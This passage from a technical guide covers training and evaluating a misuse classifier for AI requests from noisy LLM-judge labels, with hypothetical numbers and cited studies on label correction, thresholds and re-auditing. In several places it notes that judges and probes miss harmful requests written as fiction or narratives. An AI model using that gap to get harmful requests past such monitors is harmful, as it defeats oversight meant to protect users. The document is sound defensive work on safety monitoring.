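It is therefore safer to use a separate false-flag rate for each slice, which an audit measures well, and a single miss rate for all slices, unless there is better evidence about misses. For fiction, the earlier test with 200 confirmed harmful requests rewritten as fiction can provide that evidence. If the judge misses 160 of them, the miss rate for fiction is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%. If the judge also flags 0.5% of benign fiction, the classifier fits 0.005 + 0.195p to the labels on fiction. The corrected score for harmful fiction is then between 0.76 and 1, whereas a single correction would give 0.23. This assumes that real harmful fiction resembles the rewritten requests, and that the classifier can distinguish it from harmless fiction.

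### When nobody has measured the rates

Patrini and colleagues also estimate the error rates without human labels, by training a classifier on the noisy labels and looking at the examples it is most sure about. If some requests are certainly harmful, the classifier's score for them should equal one minus the miss rate. In the five-group case, the top score of 0.91 would give a miss rate of 9% instead of 20%, and the everyday requests would give a false-flag rate of 0.5% instead of 2%. Both estimates are too low because they come from the requests that the judge labels best. Patrini and colleagues found that estimating the rates was the weak point of their method even when the noise depended only on the class.

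*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SiDyP, which instead learns a correction for each example. SiDyP first trains a BERT classifier on a language model's labels and records how each text's internal representation moves during training. Texts whose representations stay far from those of others with the same label are probably mislabeled. SiDyP then lists candidate labels for each text based on its nearest neighbors among the texts that look correctly labeled. Finally, it trains a diffusion model, which learns to recover data from noise in small steps, to turn the noisy label into the true one.

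Ye and colleagues tested SiDyP on labels from five language models. It raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 7.2 points when the labeling prompt contained no examples and 7.3 points when it did. These averages come mostly from SemEval, a dataset for classifying how two things in a sentence are related. Five of the eight comparisons behind the 7.2 points use SemEval, where about half of the machine labels were wrong. With labels from Llama-3-70b, accuracy on SemEval rose from 51.6% to 64.3%. On the only two-class task, detecting claims in financial text, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 93.6% without examples in the labeling prompt and from 95.1% to 96.0% with them.

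None of the tasks concerned misuse, and accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect a class that makes up 0.5% of traffic. SiDyP also relies on a text's neighbors having mostly correct labels, but the nearest neighbors of a benign code review are other code reviews, 90% of which the judge has flagged as misuse.

### Combining judge labels with human labels

A loss can correct errors of any pattern if it uses human labels directly. The developer needs a second sample for this, because the first audit sample has to stay out of training. Suppose it has the same design, with 1,000 flagged and 4,000 unflagged requests. Let vᵢ be the number of requests that reviewed request i stands for, which is 23.9 or 244. With N requests in the pool, the combined loss is

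(1/N) [ Σ over all requests of (loss on judge label) + Σ over reviewed requests of vᵢ × (loss on human label − loss on judge label) ]

The first sum includes all of the judge's mistakes. In the second, the weighted judge-label losses equal the first sum on average, so the two cancel, leaving an estimate of the loss with human labels on all one million requests. This works no matter which requests the judge mislabels, as long as the human labels are right and every request had a known, nonzero chance of review.

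When the human and the judge agree, the difference is zero, so the whole correction comes from the labels that reviewers change. In the five-group case, they would change these on average:

| Requests | Labels changed | Wrong labels they stand for | Typical error of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, everyday subjects | 205 | 4,900 | 6% |
| Benign, other sensitive subjects | 251 | 6,000 | 5% |
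| Benign, code reviews | 377 | 9,000 | 4% |
| Harmful, written as fiction | 2.6 | 640 | 62% |
| Harmful, other | 1.5 | 360 | 82% |

This method corrects the loss on the code reviews, even if the developer never noticed that the judge was flagging them. The 377 corrections replace about 9,000 "harmful" losses with "benign" ones. Replacing the judge's label with the human one wherever both exist would do much less, because 86% of the code reviews would still be labeled "harmful". *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding et al., 2023) shows that the two approaches differ only in the weight on the reviewed examples. It also proves that simply pooling the human and judge labels can leave the error in place however much data the developer adds.

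The correction is less certain to work for harmful fiction. In about 7% of samples, the reviewers would find no harmful fiction that the judge had missed, so the loss would contain no correction for it. In the others, a few requests would each count 244 times, and the classifier might learn their particular details instead of what harmful fiction has in common.

Heavy weights also magnify human mistakes. A lone reviewer might wrongly mark about 20 harmless requests as harmful ones that the judge missed. With a weight of 244 each, they would count in the loss as about 4,900 harmful requests, nearly as many as the 5,000 real ones. Labels in this sample therefore need the same double review as those in the first sample.

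The combined loss can also fall without limit. For a false flag that a reviewer has corrected, the second sum contributes 23.9 × (B − H), or 23.9z, which keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident that the request is benign. A classifier that can pick out individual reviewed requests will push their scores to extremes. Penalizing large weights and stopping training when performance on other reviewed requests gets worse both help.

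### Where the combined loss comes from

The idea comes from statistics. In 2023 Angelopoulos and others introduced prediction-powered inference, which combines a few true labels with a model's predictions on a large dataset to estimate quantities such as averages, with valid confidence intervals. The same year, *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* proposed design-based supervised learning for social scientists who use language-model labels. The method had low bias on 18 classification tasks, but the paper warns that it is sensitive to mistakes in the human labels.

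*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four datasets of short texts. On average, both gave statistical models closer to a reference than a few expert labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning was clearly better, but its results varied more between datasets. However, both methods estimate a few numbers about a collection of texts, while a classifier has to be right about individual requests.

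Others have since used the same correction for training. *DeDPO* (2026) applies it to image generators and proves that the loss is right on average whether or not the machine labels are correct. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) multiplies every judge-label term by a weight λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the loss uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1, it is the same as the loss above. The method adjusts λ during training to keep the updates as steady as possible, so λ is generally smaller when the labeling model is less accurate.

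They tested it on cases where the labeling model was poor for one group. In one experiment, they estimated people's ages using about 700 labeled and 16,500 unlabeled photographs, and the labeling model had seen as few as ten faces of people under 30. Pooling its labels with the human ones did worse than using the human labels alone, while the combined loss did better than both. A judge that mislabels code reviews has a similar weakness, but on a much smaller share of the data.

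### What the judge's labels add

The number of human labels limits how precise the combined loss can be, however many labels the judge provides. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive this limit for the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the weights. If ρ is the correlation between the gradients from human and judge labels on the same examples, then n human labels combined with unlimited judge labels give at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) human labels. At a correlation of 0.8, the limit is about 2.8n.

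The invented judge would add much less than this if the developer chose requests for review at random. The simplest task is estimating how many of the million requests are harmful. Because of the false flags, the correlation between the judge's labels and the correct ones is only 0.36, so 5,000 random reviews combined with the judge's labels give an estimate about as precise as 5,700 random reviews alone. When the developer chooses requests by their judge labels, as the audit does, 5,000 reviews are about as precise as 15,000 random ones.

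Frankel and colleagues accept some bias in return for steadier training. Their method, ABC-Align, gives the human correction less weight when the judge's average error is small compared with the noise in the human sample. They tested it by training a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, with human labels for 5% of the examples and labels from a weaker model for the rest. The table shows the share of held-out pairs that each method predicted correctly.

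| Labeling model's agreement with people | Human labels only | Simple pooling | Shoham and colleagues' loss | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling helped when the labeling model was good and hurt when it was poor, while the loss from Shoham and colleagues never did worse than human labels alone. ABC-Align gained five points even in the last row, where the labeling model had a randomly initialized output layer and agreed with people half the time, no better than guessing. Labels that poor should add almost nothing, so part of ABC-Align's advantage probably comes from something else in the training, such as smaller or steadier updates.

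ABC-Align may also work poorly for misuse classifiers because it sets the amount of correction based on the judge's average error over all the data. The 640 wrong labels on harmful fiction are 0.06% of all labels, so they barely affect that average, and the method could leave them uncorrected because correction adds noise.

### Fine-tuning on the reviewed labels

A simpler way to use 5,000 reviewed requests is to train the classifier on the judge's labels first, then on the human labels alone. McKenzie and colleagues tested this order with activation probes for detecting high-stakes conversations. They trained the probes on synthetic data, then fine-tuned them on conversations from the kinds of sources the probes would monitor. Fine-tuning on as few as 32 of these conversations improved the probes. They also tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. With up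 to 256 of the new conversations, attention probes trained on the synthetic data first did better than those trained only on the new conversations. But GPT-4o had labeled the new conversations too, and half of them were high-stakes, so the experiment does not show how well human labels would correct a judge's errors.

Fine-tuning on correct labels is a strong baseline. Robust losses need no human labels, but generalized cross-entropy barely improved results on the language-model labels that Merdjanovska and colleagues tested. They also cite a 2023 study by Dawei Zhu and others, which found that a small set of correct labels is more useful for fine-tuning than for choosing between models. A developer with even a few hundred reviewed requests should probably fine-tune on them before trying a robust loss.

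Corrections based on error rates reduce all the reviews to a few numbers. This is efficient when the errors within each slice are random, because one well-measured false-flag rate can offset 15,000 wrong labels. But these corrections discard the useful part of the reviews when the errors follow a narrower pattern. For example, fine-tuning would show the classifier about 380 code reviews labeled benign, while the slice's average rate doesn't separate errors on code reviews from the rest.

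The choice between fine-tuning and the combined loss is less clear. Fine-tuning counts each reviewed request once instead of up to 244 times, so one mistaken human label does little harm. But it isn't guaranteed to remove the judge's errors, because the classifier may keep much of what it learned from the first million labels. Frankel et al. and Shoham et al. compared their losses with training on human labels alone and with simple pooling, but not with training on machine labels and then fine-tuning on human ones. A developer should make that comparison before adopting the more complicated loss.

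*Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) proposes using some of the human labels to fine-tune a model and the rest to correct its predictions. Its goal is to estimate an average, but a developer could split the reviewed requests the same way, fine-tuning the judge on one part and using the other in the combined loss. With 2,500 requests in each part, the combined loss would contain only one or two corrections for harmful fiction.

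Fine-tuning can also use examples that were not randomly sampled. The reviewers would find about nine harmful fictional requests, and the developer can add 200 more by having a model rewrite harmful requests as fiction. The second sum in the combined loss cannot include these rewritten requests, because their probability of being drawn from the traffic is unknown.

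## Setting the threshold and testing the classifier

Developers need to test the finished classifier on requests labeled by people, no matter how they corrected the training labels. Testing it on held-out requests labeled by the judge is cheaper but can be misleading. In the hypothetical case, ranking three classifiers by how often they agree with the judge's labels puts them in exactly the wrong order.

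| Classifier | "Harmful" requests caught, by judge labels | Precision, by judge labels | Harmful requests caught, by reference labels | Precision, by reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 16.7% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on the uncorrected labels | 53.7% | 90.4% | 84% | 29.6% |
| Exact copy of the judge | 100% | 100% | 80% | 16.7% |

The perfect classifier flags the 5,000 harmful requests and nothing else. The judge labeled 4,000 of them "harmful", so 80% of the flags look correct. But the judge also labeled 19,900 benign requests "harmful", so the classifier appears to miss all of those. The middle row is the classifier from the five-group example, which flags every code review and passes all harmful fiction.

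The audit sample can provide a first test. But if the developer has also used it to choose between repairs, loss functions or training runs, the final test needs newly reviewed requests, with one sample drawn from those the classifier flags and another from those it passes.

### A test that the labeling model never saw

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) took their training and test labels from different sources, an approach other developers could follow. Llama Guard 3 8B labeled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, and the researchers trained several small classifiers on those labels. They then scored every model, including Llama Guard, on 6,361 prompts whose labels came from other sources. If a prompt appeared in both sets, they removed the training copy.

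The test had a development slice, a clean reference slice, an adversarial slice and a slice of 600 harmless prompts, many of which resembled violations. The first three slices contained only harmful prompts, so false alarms could occur only in the fourth. The smallest generative classifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, flagged 3.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard. On the clean slice, Llama Guard had a higher average F1 across seven kinds of harm, at 0.556 compared with 0.503 for the smallest classifier.

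The small classifier raised only slightly fewer false alarms (23 against 29), and the intervals overlap. It also caught fewer of the harmful prompts (70.8% against 73.6%), so it may simply be slightly less likely to flag any prompt. Two other small classifiers trained on the same labels flagged 10.3% and 20.7% of the harmless prompts.

How the test labels were made also matters. Cruz Filho and colleagues translated each benchmark's categories into their own seven and did not check the results against human judgment. The 600 prompts treated as harmless kept the "safe" label from their original datasets. If 12 of them were harmful and the small classifier flagged all 12, about half of the flags counted as false alarms would be correct. The researchers had also used the benchmark to choose Llama Guard over other labeling models, which gives Llama Guard a slight advantage in the comparison.

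The small classifier's precision was 99.4% on this test, which had almost ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. If one request in 200 were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 8.5%. Precision in practice would probably be higher, because ordinary requests are easier to classify than the test's harmless prompts.

### Choosing a threshold when errors have different costs

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more benign ones. To choose a threshold, a developer has to decide how many false flags to accept to prevent one miss. Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds with the same weights they used to score the judges: 50 for false flags on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false flags on benign security questions.

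These weights apply to rates, and the groups differ greatly in size. In the hypothetical traffic, one percentage point is 9,450 everyday benign requests, 500 benign requests on sensitive subjects, or 50 harmful requests. A single miss therefore costs as much as about 19 everyday false flags or 25 on sensitive subjects, even though misses have a tenth of the weight of everyday false flags. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities of harm, it should flag an everyday request whenever

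p > 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%

because above that point the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false flag.

In practice, the developer tries different thresholds on human-labeled requests. Suppose three thresholds give these results for a repaired classifier:

| Threshold | False flags, everyday | False flags, sensitive | Misses | Weighted error, misses at 5 | Weighted error, misses at 1 |
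|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0% | 12% | 10% | 2.18% | 1.58% |
| Middle | 0.2% | 6% | 16% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| High | 0.05% | 2% | 30% | 2.75% | 0.69% |

The middle threshold is best with a miss weight of 5, and the high one with a weight of 1. Counts may be easier to judge than weights. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one prevents about 3,400 false flags per million requests and lets through 700 more harmful requests.

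Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 when they saw how many attacks their probes missed. After the change, their main type of probe missed 8.6% of plain attacks, down from 16.7%, and 42% of attacks written as narratives, down from 70%, but it flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, up from 0.21%. Some of the difference may come from selecting a different training run, since they used the same weights to pick the best of 100 runs.

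Their validation data contained only ordinary benign requests and plain attacks, so the weight of 2 on security questions affected the final test score but not the threshold. The threshold can account for such questions only if the data used to set it includes them.

The harm from an error also depends on what a flag does. If a flag blocks the request, a false flag leaves a user without an answer. If it only sends the request to a larger model, a false flag uses some computation, so the threshold can be much lower.

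### What goes wrong with judge labels and borrowed data

A threshold tuned on judge labels depends on how strict the judge is. If the developer sets the threshold so that the classifier flags as many requests as the judge did, it will flag 2.4% of traffic with the judge's original prompt and 1.3% with the more lenient one. In both cases, 0.5% of requests are harmful.

A limit on false flags does not help if the judge's labels are used to count them. The classifier trained on the uncorrected labels flags 14,200 requests, of which the judge had labeled only 1,360 benign. Its false-flag rate therefore appears to be 0.14%, and a developer with a limit of 0.2% would accept the classifier. The actual rate is 1.0%, but most of the false flags are code reviews that the judge had also flagged, so they are not counted.

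Even with correct labels, a threshold can produce too many false positives if it is set on benign requests that are unlike real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of benign instructions. A linear probe on Llama 2 then wrongly flagged about 20% of prompts from real users. The default threshold of 0.5 can also be far from the best one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a classifier of malicious prompts on whole datasets it had not seen in training, and the threshold with the best F1 was 0.01.

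A classifier's threshold is hard to adjust when nearly all of its scores are at 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found this pattern in 99.8% of a reasoning model's scores. At a 1% false-flag rate, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. A classifier trained with the mean absolute error may have the same problem.

### What a flag rate on live traffic can show

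Before a classifier blocks anything, the developer can run it silently on live traffic and count its flags. The share of traffic flagged is an upper limit on the share that would be wrongly refused, and measuring it requires no labels. When Cunningham and colleagues did this, their system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so it would have wrongly refused at most about one request in 2,000.

The flag rate does not measure how many harmful requests a classifier misses. A classifier that flags nothing has the lowest possible rate. In the hypothetical traffic, a rate of 0.05% would mean 500 flags per million requests, so even if every flag were correct, the classifier would miss 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful requests. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested is meant to flag only requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which may make up much less than 0.05%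 of traffic. With its flag rate, it could be catching nearly all such requests or very few, and the researchers tested detection separately.

Comparisons between flag rates also need care. The paper contrasts its 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. But it also reports 0.073% for its own version of the earlier design, and 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate systems, so the new design cannot account for the whole drop. The researchers set the thresholds of the earlier design and one intermediate system to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both flagged a smaller share of live traffic, whereas the probe tested by Tehabsim and colleagues flagged more real users' prompts than intended.

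### An acceptance check for each kind of error

An overall score can hide the types of error that the audit found, so the developer should set a limit for each type before testing. The table shows possible limits for the hypothetical case. The number of errors allowed in the test is low enough that a classifier whose true error rate equals the limit would pass at most one time in 20.

| Slice | Judge's error rate | Requests tested | Limit for the classifier | Errors allowed |
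|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, everyday subjects | 0.5% | 20,000 | 0.2% | 29 |
| Benign, other sensitive subjects | 15% | 200 | 10% | 12 |
| Benign, code reviews | 90% | 200 | 10% | 12 |
| Harmful, written as fiction | 80% | 200 | 25% | 39 |
| Harmful, other | 9% | 200 | 10% | 12 |

The first row takes less work than it seems, because people need to review only the everyday requests that the classifier flags. The other rows need 800 requests with settled labels. With samples this small, the classifier has to do clearly better than the limit to pass. A classifier that wrongly flags 8% of code reviews would pass that row only about one time in five.

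*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to certify that a classifier's error rate is below a limit by combining a small human-labeled sample with many judge labels. This could reduce the human labeling needed for everyday subjects, but it would save little on code reviews, where the judge's labels carry almost no information.

The fictional requests in the test should not come from the model that rewrote requests for training. Otherwise, the classifier could pass by recognizing that model's style. The fictional requests must also be based on harmful requests that were not used in training.

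A list of known errors does not cover errors that the audit missed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses a broader sample. Its benchmark of posts from the social network Bluesky combines random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had flagged, unflagged posts that closely resemble the flagged ones, and posts from verified organizations, which are rarely harmful. A developer could add random requests and unflagged requests that closely resemble flagged ones to the slices above.

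### When to audit again

A new judge, prompt, policy or mix of traffic calls for a new audit.

A newer judge is not always more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) made 18 comparisons between neighboring versions or sizes of judge models, and only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59% of the research proposals that a pipeline selected, with the same prompt and threshold. Neither study used safety labels, but their results are good reasons to rerun the acceptance check after an upgrade.

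An unchanged judge can also become less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift" and attributes it to changes in users, policies or the cases they produce. Suppose a security company becomes a customer and raises the number of benign code reviews from 10,000 to 30,000. The judge in our example still flags 90% of them, so its overall false-flag rate rises from 2.0% to 3.7%, and the precision of its "harmful" labels falls from 16.7% to 9.5%. *PromptOps* also warns that rewording a prompt to fix known mistakes can cause new ones elsewhere.

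Activation probes also need to be rechecked whenever the model they guard changes, because they take that model's activations as input. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, replaced the model while keeping the probes and thresholds fixed. The false-flag rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in every case. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts restored the intended rate in all nine cases of the study's first phase. That doesn't measure how many harmful requests the probe still catches, so the developer also has to rerun the probe on the harmful slices.

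The amount of new human work depends on what changed. For a new judge or prompt, the existing reference labels are enough. After a policy change, some of those labels are out of date, and people have to review the affected subjects again. When the traffic changes, people have to label a new sample. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh set, and counting how many decisions change. A changed decision may be an improvement, but the developer can use the changes to choose which requests to inspect.

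### Keeping misses in view

Once the classifier is running, the requests it flags are the easiest to review and seem to be natural training data for the next version. But the developer risks treating all unflagged requests as benign.

Suppose the developer does this with the classifier trained on the uncorrected labels. Reviewers read the 14,200 requests it flagged and correctly label the 10,000 code reviews benign and the other 4,200 requests harmful. The classifier flagged none of the 800 harmful requests written as fiction, so they enter the next training set as benign. The new classifier then scores such requests near zero, as it does when the developer drops suspect labels. Its precision is nearly 100%, compared with 29.6% for the first classifier, so it looks much better.

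*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found a gap of this kind in a real system. Reviewers agreed with 83.7% of the flags in a sample of posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labeled. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, they found 27 harmful ones, and the service had flagged only 6 of them (22%). With so few harmful posts, the share the service catches could be anywhere from about 9% to 42%, but even the top of that range is far below 83.7%. These were social media posts, many with images, so the rates do not apply to requests to an AI system.

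The developer therefore needs to review some unflagged traffic in every round and use part of it for training and part for testing. Searching for items that resemble labeled examples makes the review more efficient. The Bluesky researchers found at least 36 harmful posts, or 11%, among 336 unlabeled posts that resembled labeled ones, compared with about 2% of the unflagged posts in the random sample. But harmful fiction may look nothing like the requests the classifier already catches, so some of the review has to remain random, as in the first audit.
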